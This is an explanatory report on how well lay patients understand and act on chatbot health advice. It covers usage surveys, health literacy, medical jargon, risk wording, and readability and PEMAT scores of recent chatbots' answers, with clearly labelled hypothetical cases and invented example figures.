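# Do clinically correct chatbot answers help patients act? Comprehension, register and actionability in medical AI advice

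## What lies between a correct answer and a patient acting on it?

Many people ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about health. These chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Researchers who test them on medicine have mostly looked at clinical accuracy, meaning whether an answer agrees with qualified clinicians or guidelines. But a lay patient, meaning a person without medical training who wants advice for themselves or for someone they care for, also has to understand the answer and act sensibly on it, often while alone and worried. A randomised study at Oxford found that lay people chose care no better with accurate models than without them.

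### How many people ask

More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published in July. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gave the figure as one in four of more than 800 million regular users, or a little over 200 million. Both are the company's own counts, and it may have defined "health" differently each time.

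Independent surveys show the same trend. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. An earlier KFF (2026) poll, from late February and early March, found that 32% had used AI for health advice in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of the 3,488 adults surveyed said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

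*The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), a King's College London survey of 2,093 UK adults conducted in March 2026, found that 15% of the public had asked a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP (a family doctor) or another part of the National Health Service. These people were using a chatbot for self-triage, a lay person's own decision about whether, where and how soon to seek care. A misunderstanding can do the most damage in this use. Among people who had used AI for health advice, 39% said one reason was that they were unsure whether their concern was serious enough for a GP, and 21% had at some time decided against seeking professional care because of something a chatbot told them. Some of that 21% were surely right to stay at home, but the survey does not show how many.

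Only 5% of the health users Kikuchi and colleagues surveyed found the information unhelpful. This is weak evidence that they understood it, since a person who has misread an answer can still find it helpful.

### From question to action

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman takes a ten-hour flight. Two days later, on a Friday evening, she notices that one calf is swollen and sore, and she asks a chatbot about it. A swollen calf after long sitting can mean a blood clot in a deep vein, and the clot can travel to the lungs, so a doctor should see her the same day.

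A woman whose calf has swollen after a long flight first has to tell the model what matters, and she may well leave out the flight because it doesn't seem medical to her. The model then has to answer correctly. Suppose it writes that "unilateral calf oedema after prolonged immobility warrants same-day assessment to exclude deep vein thrombosis", which few clinicians would dispute. She has to understand that sentence and recognise that it applies to her, although the same reply also covers muscle strains, stretching and compression socks. She has to judge how urgent the problem is, and whether "same-day" still means today if her doctor's surgery closed an hour ago. Then she has to decide what to do, perhaps with a husband beside her who is sure it is only cramp. To act on that decision, she needs an open clinic, a way of getting there and, in many countries, money.

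Patients may need money and an open clinic to act on an answer, which is easy to forget because neither has to do with language. In KFF's March poll, 19% of Americans who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using it, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider or of an appointment. Among users with household incomes under $40,000, 32% named cost. These people may understand the advice "See a doctor today" perfectly and still be unable to follow it.

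Losses along the way multiply. Write *p*₁ for the probability that the patient tells the model what matters, *p*₂ for the probability that the model then answers correctly, and so on up to *p*₇, each on the condition that everything before it went well. The probability that the answer leads to the right action is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆ × *p*₇

If every probability is 90%, *P* is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If every one is 80%, *P* falls to about 21%. These numbers and the more uneven ones in the table are invented.

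| Step | Invented probability of success | Patients still on course, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient tells the model what matters | 85% | 85 |
| Model answers correctly | 95% | 81 |
| Patient understands the answer | 85% | 69 |
| Patient picks out the relevant point | 90% | 62 |
| Patient judges the urgency correctly | 80% | 49 |
| Patient decides on the right action | 90% | 44 |
| Patient is able to carry it out | 85% | 38 |

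No single figure in the table looks alarming, yet 62 of every 100 patients drop out at some step. Raising the model's accuracy from 95% to 100% would increase the number who remain only from 38 to 40, while raising the figure for judging urgency from 80% to 90% would increase it to about 43.

The arithmetic is a simplification. It counts only people who do the right thing because of the answer, but a frightened patient may understand none of it and still correctly go straight to the emergency department. It also assumes that patients move through the steps in one direction, when in a conversation they can go back and ask again.

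### Words that are easy to confuse

*Register* is the variety of language suited to a setting and audience. A doctor who writes "pt c/o SOB" in the notes will ask the patient, "Are you short of breath?" The chatbot's sentence about the swollen calf is in the register clinicians use with each other. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* that most hospital discharge letters are also written in this register, even though patients take them home.

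*Readability* scores estimate how hard a text is to read from surface features such as sentence length and syllable count. The instruction "Call us if your INR is high" gets an excellent score because the sentence and its words are short, but it is useless to anyone who does not know that INR measures how slowly blood clots.

A human rater can catch that problem. *Understandability* is a rater's judgement that people of varied backgrounds could grasp a text's main messages, as when a pharmacist reads a draft leaflet on inhalers and marks every unexplained term. Checklists such as the PEMAT (Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool) turn such judgements into a score, but the score still describes the text rather than the reader. *Comprehension* is what a reader has understood, and it can be observed only when the reader answers questions, explains the text or does something. For example,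 a father shows whether he understood the label on a bottle of fever syrup by whether he measures out the right dose. To measure comprehension, Holderried and colleagues asked participants open questions and told them to answer in their own words, without copying from the letter.

*Actionability* is the degree to which a text lets readers identify specific steps they can take. A text can be easy to understand without being very actionable. Everyone knows what "stay active" means, but "walk for twenty minutes after lunch every day" is much more actionable.

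*Health literacy*, finally, is a person's ability to find, understand, judge and use health information. Someone taking a new antibiotic uses health literacy when they look up whether they can drink wine with dinner, understand the explanation, notice that one of the websites is selling supplements, and skip the wine.

### How common is limited health literacy?

Estimates of health literacy depend a good deal on how it is measured. Some instruments use tasks, such as the S-TOFHLA (Short Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults), a seven-minute reading test. It has two passages, one on preparing for a stomach X-ray and one on applying for public health insurance. Every fifth to seventh word is missing, and the person chooses from four options for each of the 36 gaps. A score of 22 or lower counts as limited health literacy. The test is hard to fake, but it covers little besides reading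 and does not show whether someone can find information or tell good advice from bad.

The largest American task-based assessment took place in 2003, when more than 19,000 people aged 16 and over worked through printed health materials. In *The Health Literacy of America's Adults*, Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues (2006) sorted them into four levels. 14% were Below Basic, 22% Basic, 53% Intermediate and 12% Proficient. A typical task at the lowest level is to read short instructions and find out what one may drink before a medical test. The National Center for Education Statistics released a sample question whose correct answer was that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. 74% of all adults answered it correctly, compared with 10% of those at Below Basic.

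Together, the two lower levels account for 36% of adults, who are described as having limited health literacy. Researchers still quote this figure in 2026, although the data are more than twenty years old. Age makes a large difference. Among people aged 65 and over, 29% are at Below Basic and only 3% are Proficient, according to *Percent of adults in each health literacy level, United States, 2003*, a table from the same assessment.

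Other surveys rely on people's own ratings of difficulty. In June and July 2025, Fransen, Meulman and colleagues surveyed 11,441 adults for the Dutch public health institute RIVM, with 47 questions about how easy or difficult they find tasks such as understanding a doctor's explanation (*Gezondheidsvaardigheden in Nederland*, 2026). Of these adults, 52.8% had difficulty finding, understanding, judging or using health information, and judging it gave them the most trouble. A shorter questionnaire of the same family had recently put the Dutch figure at around 35%. Because estimates differ this much within one country, comparisons between countries may not mean much. China's National Health Commission, for example, counted 33.69% of people as health literate in 2025, leaving two thirds who were not (China Daily, *China reports steady growth of health literacy*, 2026). The official figures do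 show that limited health literacy is common, affecting between a third of adults and well over half.

People with limited health literacy are probably underrepresented among today's chatbot users, but there are many of them, and studies that recruit young graduates will miss them. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of college graduates use chatbots for health, against 23% of people with a high school education or less, and that only 17% of people aged 65 and over do. KFF found a flatter pattern, with about three in ten people using them monthly across levels of education. Older groups may be catching up, since NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the largest recent increases among adults aged 45 and over.

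### From the leaflet to the conversation

Medicine had rules on plain language long before chatbots. In 1970 American regulators began to require a patient leaflet with the contraceptive pill, and a 1992 European directive required package leaflets to use terms patients can understand. These rules were needed because most treatment happens at home, where patients measure doses and watch for warning signs without a clinician there to correct mistakes. Holderried and colleagues cite earlier studies in which up to 78% of patients misunderstood key elements of their hospital care and discharge instructions, and about half of patients on several medicines misread at least one dosage instruction.

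A leaflet has the same text for everybody, so its writer must guess what readers know and which of them are in danger. A chatbot can avoid much of that guesswork because it can ask a woman with a swollen calf whether she has travelled lately, and replace "oedema" with "swelling" when she seems lost. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about dangers, but it lists as a real benefit that a chatbot, unlike a static web page, can explain something again in other words as often as the patient likes. In a July 2026 YouGov survey of 2,100 UK adults, 21% named easier follow-up questions as an advantage of AI tools for health information, though 39% saw no advantage.

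However, people ask follow-up questions only when they know they are confused. If the woman takes "to exclude deep vein thrombosis" to mean that the chatbot has already excluded it, she will feel reassured and close the window. Clinicians address this with teach-back, in which they ask patients to say in their own words what they will do and then correct any misunderstanding. A chatbot could do the same by ending its answer with a single question.

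Chatbots may not do any of this unprompted. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it gave to free users, has become better at asking for relevant context and making complex information easier to understand. It measures this with scenarios and scoring rubrics that physicians helped write, which assess the model's replies but not what patients understood from them. The possible gain is still large. In the invented arithmetic, if asking, adapting and checking repaired half of the failures at every step, each 80% would become 90%, and the number of patients who reach the right action would rise from 21 in 100 to 48.

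## Why do patients misread language that clinicians find clear?

Some of the worst obstacles to understanding are familiar words, because patients rarely notice that they have misread them. A patient who doesn't know the word "oedema" usually realises it and can look it up or ask. But she will probably read "negative" or "rare" without checking what the clinician means, because she has used those words all her life.

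Researchers have studied these obstacles mostly in labels, leaflets, hospital notes and doctors' speech rather than in chatbot answers. The findings probably apply to chatbot answers too, because chatbots draw on the same language. DeVerna and colleagues point out that experts often write authoritative online health content for clinicians rather than patients.

### Technical words and abbreviations

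*Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information* reports that 375 people, 71% of them with a college-level education, did not understand 20.2% of the words on over-the-counter drug labels. They had the most trouble with technical terms such as "cyanosis" (a bluish colour from lack of oxygen) and "enteric coating" (a layer that stops a tablet dissolving in the stomach).

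Patients can also misunderstand technical words they think they know. *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents' Use of Jargon* cites "fracture" and "benign" as examples. Even knowing the correct definition may not be enough. In *Perspective of Patients With Metastatic Breast Cancer on Electronic Access*, one woman knew that "progression" meant her cancer had expanded, but she could not tell what it meant to have cancer in three or four bones rather than one.

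Abbreviations are the easiest of these problems to fix. Grossman Liu, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*, randomised 60 American heart-failure patients to read clinical text with ten common terms either abbreviated or written out. Patients understood 62% of the abbreviations and 95% of the full terms. Only 20% of those who saw "HF" recognised the abbreviation for their own condition, while everyone who saw "heart failure" understood it. Writing a term out doesn't help much if the full term is also jargon. In the study, 37% understood "MI" and 53% understood "myocardial infarction", a difference that could be chance in groups of 30, so the text needed the plain term "heart attack" instead. Clinicians had expected patients to do much better.

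### Ordinary words with a medical meaning

In *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases* (JAMA Network Open, 2022), Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues surveyed 215 adults without medical training at the 2021 Minnesota State Fair. The volunteers answered 13 questions about phrases doctors say or write. Whether they read the phrases or heard an actor speak them made little difference to their answers.

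| Phrase | Intended meaning | Correct, out of 215 |
|---|---|---|
| "You do not have an infection in your blood" | No blood infection | 208 (97%) |
| Cancer screening results "are negative" | No sign of cancer | 207 (96%) |
| "Your blood culture was negative" | No blood infection | 186 (87%) |
| "Your chest x-ray was unremarkable" | Good news | 171 (80%) |
| "Your tumor is progressing" | The cancer is getting worse | 170 (79%) |
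| "Nothing by mouth after 4 pm" | Do not eat or drink | 162 (75%) |
| "Your nodes are positive" | The cancer has spread | 143 (67%) |
| "Neuro exam is grossly intact" | Good news | 89 (41%) |
| "Bugs in your urine" | A urinary infection | 62 (29%) |
| X-ray findings "were quite impressive" | Generally bad news | 44 (20%) |
| "NPO at 8 am" | Do not eat or drink | 24 (11%) |
| "Have you been febrile?" | Have you had a fever? | 20 (9%) |
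| "Occult infection" | A hidden infection | 4 (2%) |

Part of the spread comes from the question format. Some questions let people choose between good news, bad news and unsure, while others asked them to write down the meaning, which is much harder to guess. But guessing between good and bad news would give the right answer about half the time, and only 20% were right about the "impressive" X-ray, probably because the everyday meaning of the word misled many of them. More people connected an "occult infection" with a curse than knew it meant a hidden one.

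"Positive" and "negative" confuse patients because a positive result is usually welcome except in medicine. In *Patient Recommendations for the Content and Design of Electronic Returns*, a person with a negative genetic test result still wondered, "Is negative good or bad?" People may be getting used to medical meanings. In a British study from 2001, only 43% of 105 adults understood "positive nodes" and 52% knew that a progressing tumour was bad news, compared with 67% and 79% in Gotlieb and colleagues' Minnesota study. Gotlieb and colleagues suspect that COVID testing taught people what "positive" and "negative" mean in medicine, although that would not explain the gain for "progressing". Their volunteers were also unusually well educated (65% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35% of Americans), so the general public may do worse, although education predicted the answers to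 only two of the phrases.

Doctors who mean to avoid jargon often use it anyway, which specialists call "jargon oblivion". One likely reason is that words like "impressive" and "progressing" don't look like jargon to people who use them every day. A chatbot instructed to "avoid medical terms" could easily leave such words in too.

### Words for probability and urgency

The European Commission defines "rare" side effects as those that occur in 0.01% to 0.1% of people who take a drug. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that lay people's average estimates for "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, at least 70 times the official maximum. Their average estimates for "common" ranged from 34% to 71%.

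Numbers reduce the error but don't eliminate it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, describe a study of 120 patients taking cholesterol-lowering statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" estimated the risk at 18.0% on average, while those who read the equivalent number estimated it at 2.1%, which is still far too high. In the studies that *Words or numbers?* pooled, only between 9% and 50% of the people who received a number gave the correct probability afterwards. Many clinicians prefer words because they expect numbers to confuse patients, but in 10 of the 12 samples where researchers asked patients, a majority wanted numbers, alone or alongside words.

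These misreadings can influence decisions. A patient who thinks a "rare" side effect affects one person in six has a reason not to take the tablets. A chatbot that calls a complication rare to reassure someone may well frighten them instead.

Researchers have tested words for urgency much less. "See a doctor promptly" could mean tonight to one reader and this week to another. In *Navigating and making sense of urgent and emergency care processes and provision*, members of a public panel agreed that "urgent" meant quickly or immediately, but struggled to say how the definition should include time. The interviews in *Making non-emergent abnormal results actionable*, from two health examination centres in China, suggest that a written date range could help. One woman with an abnormal blood sugar result had received one for repeating the test, and said, "It became a task, not a fear." These discussions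 and interviews show that people want a time limit, but not how often the lack of one leads them to wait too long.

### Percentages and natural frequencies

Percentages cause most trouble when a reader has to combine several of them, as with a screening test. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes a test for hidden blood in the stool. Suppose that 0.3% of people have colon cancer, that the test is positive in 50% of those who have it, and that it is also positive in 3% of those who don't. Someone who tests positive wants to know how likely cancer is. Bayes' rule, which combines the three figures, gives

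P(cancer | positive) = (0.003 × 0.5) / (0.003 × 0.5 + 0.997 × 0.03) ≈ 0.048

or about 5%. When Hoffrage and Gigerenzer put this question to 24 experienced physicians, the answers ranged from 1% to 99%.

*Natural frequencies* use counts of people to express the same facts. Out of 10,000 people, 30 have colon cancer, and 15 of those 30 test positive. Of the 9,970 without cancer, about 299 also test positive. So only 15 of the 314 people who test positive have cancer, or about one in 21. The counts already reflect how rare the disease is, which most people forget to consider. Of another 24 physicians who received natural frequencies, 16 found the right answer.

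Those participants were doctors, but a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, which Krauss and co-workers at the University of Regensburg discuss, covers problems of this kind more broadly. Only 4% of participants solved them when the numbers were given as probabilities, compared with 24% when they were given as natural frequencies. Natural frequencies helped a lot, but about three quarters of people still failed, so a chatbot would do better to give the final figure than to leave the patient to work it out.

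For a single risk, natural frequencies have no such advantage. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that percentages were the clearest format and that "1 in x" made the same risk seem largest. Ancker, Benda and colleagues also list "1 in X" among the formats that change how people perceive a risk (*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*). *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends either percentages or simple frequencies, as long as the sentence names the group and the period. For example, "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" is clearer than "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which leaves readers unsure whose chance it is and over how long.

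### Conditions the reader cannot check

Medical advice often ends with a condition, such as "seek help if symptoms worsen". To use it, a patient has to know which signs count, recognise them, and compare them with how things were before.

Many people don't know which signs indicate an emergency. *Caregiver awareness of pediatric respiratory red-flag signs and emergency activation intentions* surveyed 2,702 people caring for children in one Chinese province. Of these caregivers, 71.0% recognised blue lips or a blue face as an emergency, but only 44.5% recognised a harsh noise when breathing at rest and 40.7% recognised pauses in breathing. Overall, 22.9% reached the study's threshold for adequate awareness.

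Recognising a sign in a real child is a different skill. In *Parents are poor at labelling wheeze in children*, Shanmugam, Nathan and colleagues (2016) played parents video clips of noisy breathing, asked them to name the sound, and found that they were poor at labelling wheeze. Counting can also be difficult. In interviews for *Content validation of a caregiver diary to monitor severity and recovery*, four of 21 caregivers had trouble with items that involved counting, including how to count a child's breaths. Three of the four had been to university or college.

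Parents in *Signs of deterioration in infants discharged home following congenital heart surgery* had often heard about the warning signs in hospital but could not always spot them at home. One first-time parent did not know what was normal for a healthy baby. A few found the signs much easier to see once someone had pointed them out on their own child, which a chatbot that exchanges only text can't do.

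Doctors are also sometimes vague about when patients should seek further help. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* analyses recorded calls in which general practitioners gave 36 warnings about persistent symptoms. In 12 of those warnings, they did not say how long the symptoms would have to last. Patients may not notice that they lack this information. *Patient-Reported Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* found that only 4% to 8% of patients reported poor understanding, but it cites earlier work by Engel and colleagues in which 79% did not fully know when to return. The studies covered different patients and hospitals, which may explain part of the difference.

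### Instructions buried among explanations

A reader can miss the most important sentence in a text even when every sentence is easy to understand. Yang and colleagues describe a test of three medicine leaflets that met European rules. Users found only 75% of the topics they looked for, but understood about 90% of what they found. They therefore found and understood about two thirds of the topics, and most of the failures were in finding the information. These users knew what to look for, but a patient reading a chatbot's answer doesn't know that, for example, the fourth paragraph contains an instruction to go to hospital.

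One explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which holds that people can work with only a little new information at a time. *Intrinsic load* comes from the material itself, such as a dose that changes with each blood test, and a writer can reduce it only a little. *Extraneous load* comes from the presentation, including jargon, abbreviations and poor structure. The remaining capacity is available for understanding and remembering, which the theory calls *germane load*. A patient decoding "NPO" has less attention left for working out when to stop eating. Holderried and colleagues use the theory to interpret their comparison of hospital letters with GPT-4 rewrites, but they measured what readers understood, not cognitive load.

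Instructions with several parts are harder to understand. Davis, Wolf and colleagues (2006) found in *Low literacy impairs comprehension of prescription drug warning labels* that patients at every level of literacy understood single-step warnings better than multi-step ones. Yang and colleagues report a similar pattern for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Of 710 people who tested a label, 98.2% understood that they should give the first dose and 90.3% that they should call emergency services immediately, but only 81.1% understood the whole sequence of checking, giving the drug and calling.

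### Reading a label and counting out the pills

In a 2006 study of prescription labels, Terry Davis of Louisiana State University and colleagues distinguished reading a label from knowing how to follow it. *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions* (Lin, 2007) reports that the researchers interviewed 395 patients in the waiting rooms of three American clinics in 2003 and 2004. They showed each patient five labelled pill bottles and asked how they would take the medicine. Doctors who knew nothing about the patients then judged whether the dose, timing and duration were right. Of 1,975 answers, 374 were wrong, and about half of those errors concerned the dose.

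One label, for the cough medicine guaifenesin, told patients to take two tablets by mouth twice daily. Patients who stated this correctly then had to count out one day's tablets. The correct count was four, a number not printed on the label. According to MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading*, 84% of all patients could state the instruction. The correct number was counted out by 80% of patients with adequate literacy, 63% of those with marginal literacy and 35% of those who read at or below sixth-grade level.

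A patient who correctly repeats "two tablets twice a day" but sets out only two tablets for the day would take half the prescribed dose. The researchers acknowledged that the task may test arithmetic more than reading, but patients need both at home. The study did not observe patients at home, so it does not show how many took the wrong dose. It does show that a patient can pass teach-back by repeating the instruction, unless the clinician or chatbot asks something like "How many tablets will you have taken by bedtime?"

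### One answer in two registers

In another hypothetical case, a 71-year-old man takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat, and iron tablets for anaemia. On Saturday morning he tells a chatbot that his stools have turned black and sticky and asks whether it matters. A correct answer in clinical register might be:

> Dark stools have several causes, and oral iron commonly produces benign discolouration. In a patient on a DOAC, however, black, tarry stools may represent melaena secondary to an upper GI bleed, and prompt ED assessment is indicated. Anticoagulation should not be discontinued without medical advice because of the thromboembolic risk. Haematemesis or signs of haemodynamic compromise warrant an emergency ambulance.

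A doctor would have no trouble with this. The man could go wrong at almost every clause.

| Wording | Obstacle | What may happen |
|---|---|---|
| The opening sentence about iron | The instruction comes after a harmless explanation | He takes iron, feels relieved and stops reading |
| "commonly" | A vague word for probability | He assumes that iron is the likeliest cause in his case |
| "melaena", "thromboembolic", "haematemesis" | Technical words | He skips them |
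| "DOAC", "GI", "ED" | Abbreviations | He doesn't realise that his apixaban is a DOAC, or that the ED is the emergency department |
| "secondary to" | Ordinary words with a medical meaning, here "caused by" | He thinks the bleed is a minor matter |
| "prompt" | No time limit | He waits for his own doctor to open on Monday |
| "assessment is indicated" | Nobody in the sentence has to do anything | He expects someone to contact him |
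| "signs of haemodynamic compromise" | A condition he cannot check | He doesn't know when to call an ambulance |

A plain answer with the same content could read:

> Go to a hospital emergency department now. Black, sticky poo can mean you are bleeding in your stomach or gut, and apixaban makes bleeding harder to stop. Call an ambulance if you vomit blood or something that looks like coffee grounds, if you faint or nearly faint, or if you are pale and clammy with a racing heart. Don't stop apixaban on your own, because a blood clot could form. Ask the emergency doctor about your next dose. Iron tablets can also turn poo black, but don't assume they are the cause.

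The first sentence of the plain answer gives the action and the time limit, and the second gives the reason. The plain answer is longer than the clinical one, mostly because it replaces "haemodynamic compromise" with a list of things the man can see or feel. Its writer also had to decide that "prompt" meant "now", a medical judgement that readers of the clinical version have to make themselves.

Even after rewriting, the answer tells the man not to stop apixaban on his own, although the drug may be causing his bleeding. That sounds contradictory in any register, and he can follow the advice only if he understands that apixaban both worsens bleeding and protects him from a stroke.

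## How readable and actionable are chatbot answers when experts score them?

The plain version of the blood-thinner answer looks easier than the clinical one, and researchers commonly measure the difference in two ways. They can apply a readability formula, which counts words, sentences and syllables, or have an expert judge the text using a checklist such as the PEMAT. Both methods are inexpensive because they don't require patients, and researchers have applied them to chatbot answers about many diseases.

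### What the formulas count

The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade that a reader must have reached to follow a text. It uses only two averages:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

For the two versions of the blood-thinner answer, the counts are as follows.

| | Clinical version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 60 | 92 |
| Sentences | 4 | 6 |
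| Syllables | 128 | 128 |
| Words per sentence | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| Syllables per word | 2.13 | 1.39 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 15.4 | 6.8 |

By coincidence, both versions have 128 syllables. Their sentences are also about equally long, so practically the whole difference of more than eight grades comes from the length of the words. (These counts treat "GI" as two syllables, the way people say it. Software that counts each abbreviation as one syllable would put the clinical version about half a grade lower.)

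The American Medical Association and the US National Institutes of Health recommend that patient materials be written at or below a sixth-grade reading level (ages 11 to 12), according to *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* (Hang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Other recommendations allow up to eighth grade. The plain version is slightly above the sixth-grade limit.

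SMOG (Simple Measure of Gobbledygook) looks at long words only. If a text has *S* sentences and *P* words of three or more syllables, then

SMOG grade = 1.0430 × √(30 × *P* ÷ *S*) + 3.1291

SMOG is meant for samples of at least 30 sentences. Many chatbot answers are shorter than that, so their SMOG grades are rough.

### School grades of recent chatbots

Most recent studies put chatbot answers far above the recommended reading level. In August 2026, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, asked three chatbots 20 questions about pulmonary contusion, a bruise of the lung. The median Flesch-Kincaid grade was 16.9 for GPT-5.6, 14.0 for Doubao-Seed-2.1 and 13.8 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, all university levels. The readability formulas did not agree closely. For the GPT-5.6 answers, SMOG gave 14.9 and a third formula,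 based on character counts, gave 18.3.

In July 2026, Hang and colleagues collected chatbot answers to 30 questions about oesophageal cancer. The mean reading grade level was 13.6 for ChatGPT-5.5 Instant, 13.7 for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and 15.7 for Doubao. Answers about daily care were the easiest to read, and answers about treatment were the hardest.

Expert-written answers also exceed the recommended reading level. *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with experts' answers to 50 questions from American government health websites. The experts' answers averaged grade 11.5, compared with 14.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16.9 for GPT-5. Prompting GPT-5 for an empathetic tone lowered its grade to 10.0, so instructions can change its usual level.

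Cherif, Alagna and colleagues (2026) found much lower grades in *A Comparison of a Customized Peripheral Artery Disease (PAD)-Specific Generative AI Chatbot*. On 28 October 2025, they typed ten questions about narrowed leg arteries into the free web versions of three chatbots. The median grade was 7.5 for ChatGPT-5, 8.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

GPT-5's answers score at grade 16.9 in one study and 7.5 in another, and the reason is unclear. The studies asked different questions, accessed the model in different ways and gave it different instructions. Bulleted lists may also contribute, because a readability calculator that treats each bullet as a sentence will report a lower grade than one that treats the whole list as a single sentence. A reading level for GPT-5 means little without the questions and settings used to measure it.

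Cherif and colleagues also tested their own chatbot, VERA, built on the older GPT-4o. It draws on guidelines and articles that vascular specialists selected, and its instructions ask for an empathetic tone and a fifth-grade reading level. VERA answers the question, adds one relevant fact and invites a follow-up. Its median reading grade was 6.6, the lowest of the four chatbots but still above the fifth-grade target. Experts rated its answers about as accurate as those of the other chatbots but significantly less comprehensive.

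### What a school grade leaves out

The formula can give a better grade to text that is harder to understand. Replacing "apixaban" with "your DOAC" in the plain blood-thinner answer lowers the grade from 6.8 to 6.3, because "DOAC" has fewer syllables. But the man knows the name on his tablets and has probably never heard of a DOAC, so he would understand less.

Moving "Go to a hospital emergency department now" from the beginning to the end leaves the grade at 6.8 because the formula does not account for sentence order. Deleting that sentence, the main instruction, raises the grade only to 6.9.

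Patients' impressions can also contradict the formula. Barone and colleagues asked patients to rate how comprehensible the answers were, with higher ratings being better. The expert-written answers, at grade 11.5, received a mean rating of 2.1, and GPT-5's answers, at grade 16.9, received 3.2. These opinions do not prove that the patients understood the answers, but they suggest that something other than sentence and word length, perhaps the organisation of the answer, mattered more to these readers.

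A low reading grade therefore doesn't guarantee a usable answer, but a high one is still a useful warning, since few patients will cope well with text at grade 17.

### How the PEMAT works

The version of the PEMAT for printed material, PEMAT-P, has 17 items on understandability and 7 on actionability. Raters mark each item "agree" (1 point), "disagree" (0 points) or "not applicable", and the score for each part is

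Score = 100% × (items marked "agree") ÷ (items that apply)

The usual threshold for an acceptable text is 70% on each part. *Evaluating large language models using the Type 2 Diabetes Health Education guideline* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) prints all the items in full. The table below applies nine of them, slightly shortened, to the blood-thinner answer. The first four concern understandability and the other five actionability.

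| PEMAT-P item | Clinical version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Uses common, everyday language | Disagree | Agree |
| Defines medical terms | Disagree | Agree |
| Uses the active voice | Disagree | Agree |
| Does not expect the reader to calculate | Agree | Agree |
| Clearly identifies at least one action | Agree | Agree |
| Addresses the reader directly when describing actions | Disagree | Agree |
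| Breaks actions into manageable, explicit steps | Disagree | Agree |
| Provides a tangible tool, such as a checklist, where it could help | Disagree | Disagree |
| Uses visual aids where they could make it easier to act | Disagree | Disagree |

These marks are debatable. A strict rater might say that "prompt ED assessment is indicated" does not clearly identify an action for a patient. The two remaining actionability items, on explaining calculations and using charts, do not apply, so the clinical version scores one out of five (20%) for actionability and the plain version scores three out of five (60%).

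The plain version tells the man where to go, when to go, when to call an ambulance and what to do about his tablets, but it scores 60%, below the 70% threshold, because it has no checklist and no picture. A rater who thinks a picture would not help someone who needs to leave for hospital now can mark that item "not applicable", which raises the score to three out of four, or 75%. Excluding the checklist as well raises it to 100%. The score therefore depends on which items the rater counts, and many raters could reasonably disagree about that.

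### Scores from almost nothing to 100%

Published scores for chatbots vary just as widely. *Large language models and child mortality* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the lowest, from a test of four models on the leading causes of death in children under five. *Comparison of Japanese Mpox (Monkeypox) Health Education Materials and Texts* (Ito, Furukawa and colleagues, 2025) also reports very low scores, from a comparison of GPT-4o with web pages. The highest scores come from *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education* (Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan, 2026), which asked chatbots what people with braces or clear aligners can eat and drink.

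| Topic | Models and date of data | Understandability | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child mortality (Yang and colleagues) | ChatGPT-4.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Bing AI, Gemini; September 2024 | 77% | 0% |
| Mpox, in Japanese (Ito and colleagues) | GPT-4o; August 2024 | 77.1% (web pages 66.8%) | 5.3% (web pages 37.3%) |
| Peripheral artery disease (Cherif and colleagues) | ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, VERA; October 2025 | 100% | 20% to 45% |
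| Oesophageal cancer (Hang and colleagues) | ChatGPT-5.5 Instant, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, Doubao; July 2026 | 80% | 60% |
| Type 2 diabetes (Huang and colleagues) | ChatGPT-4.1, Claude 4.0, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE Bot 4.5 Turbo; July 2025 | 83% to 92% | 60% for three models, 75% for ERNIE Bot |
| Pulmonary contusion (Xu and colleagues) | GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Doubao-Seed-2.1; August 2026 | 73% to 84% | 80%, 80% and 58.5% |
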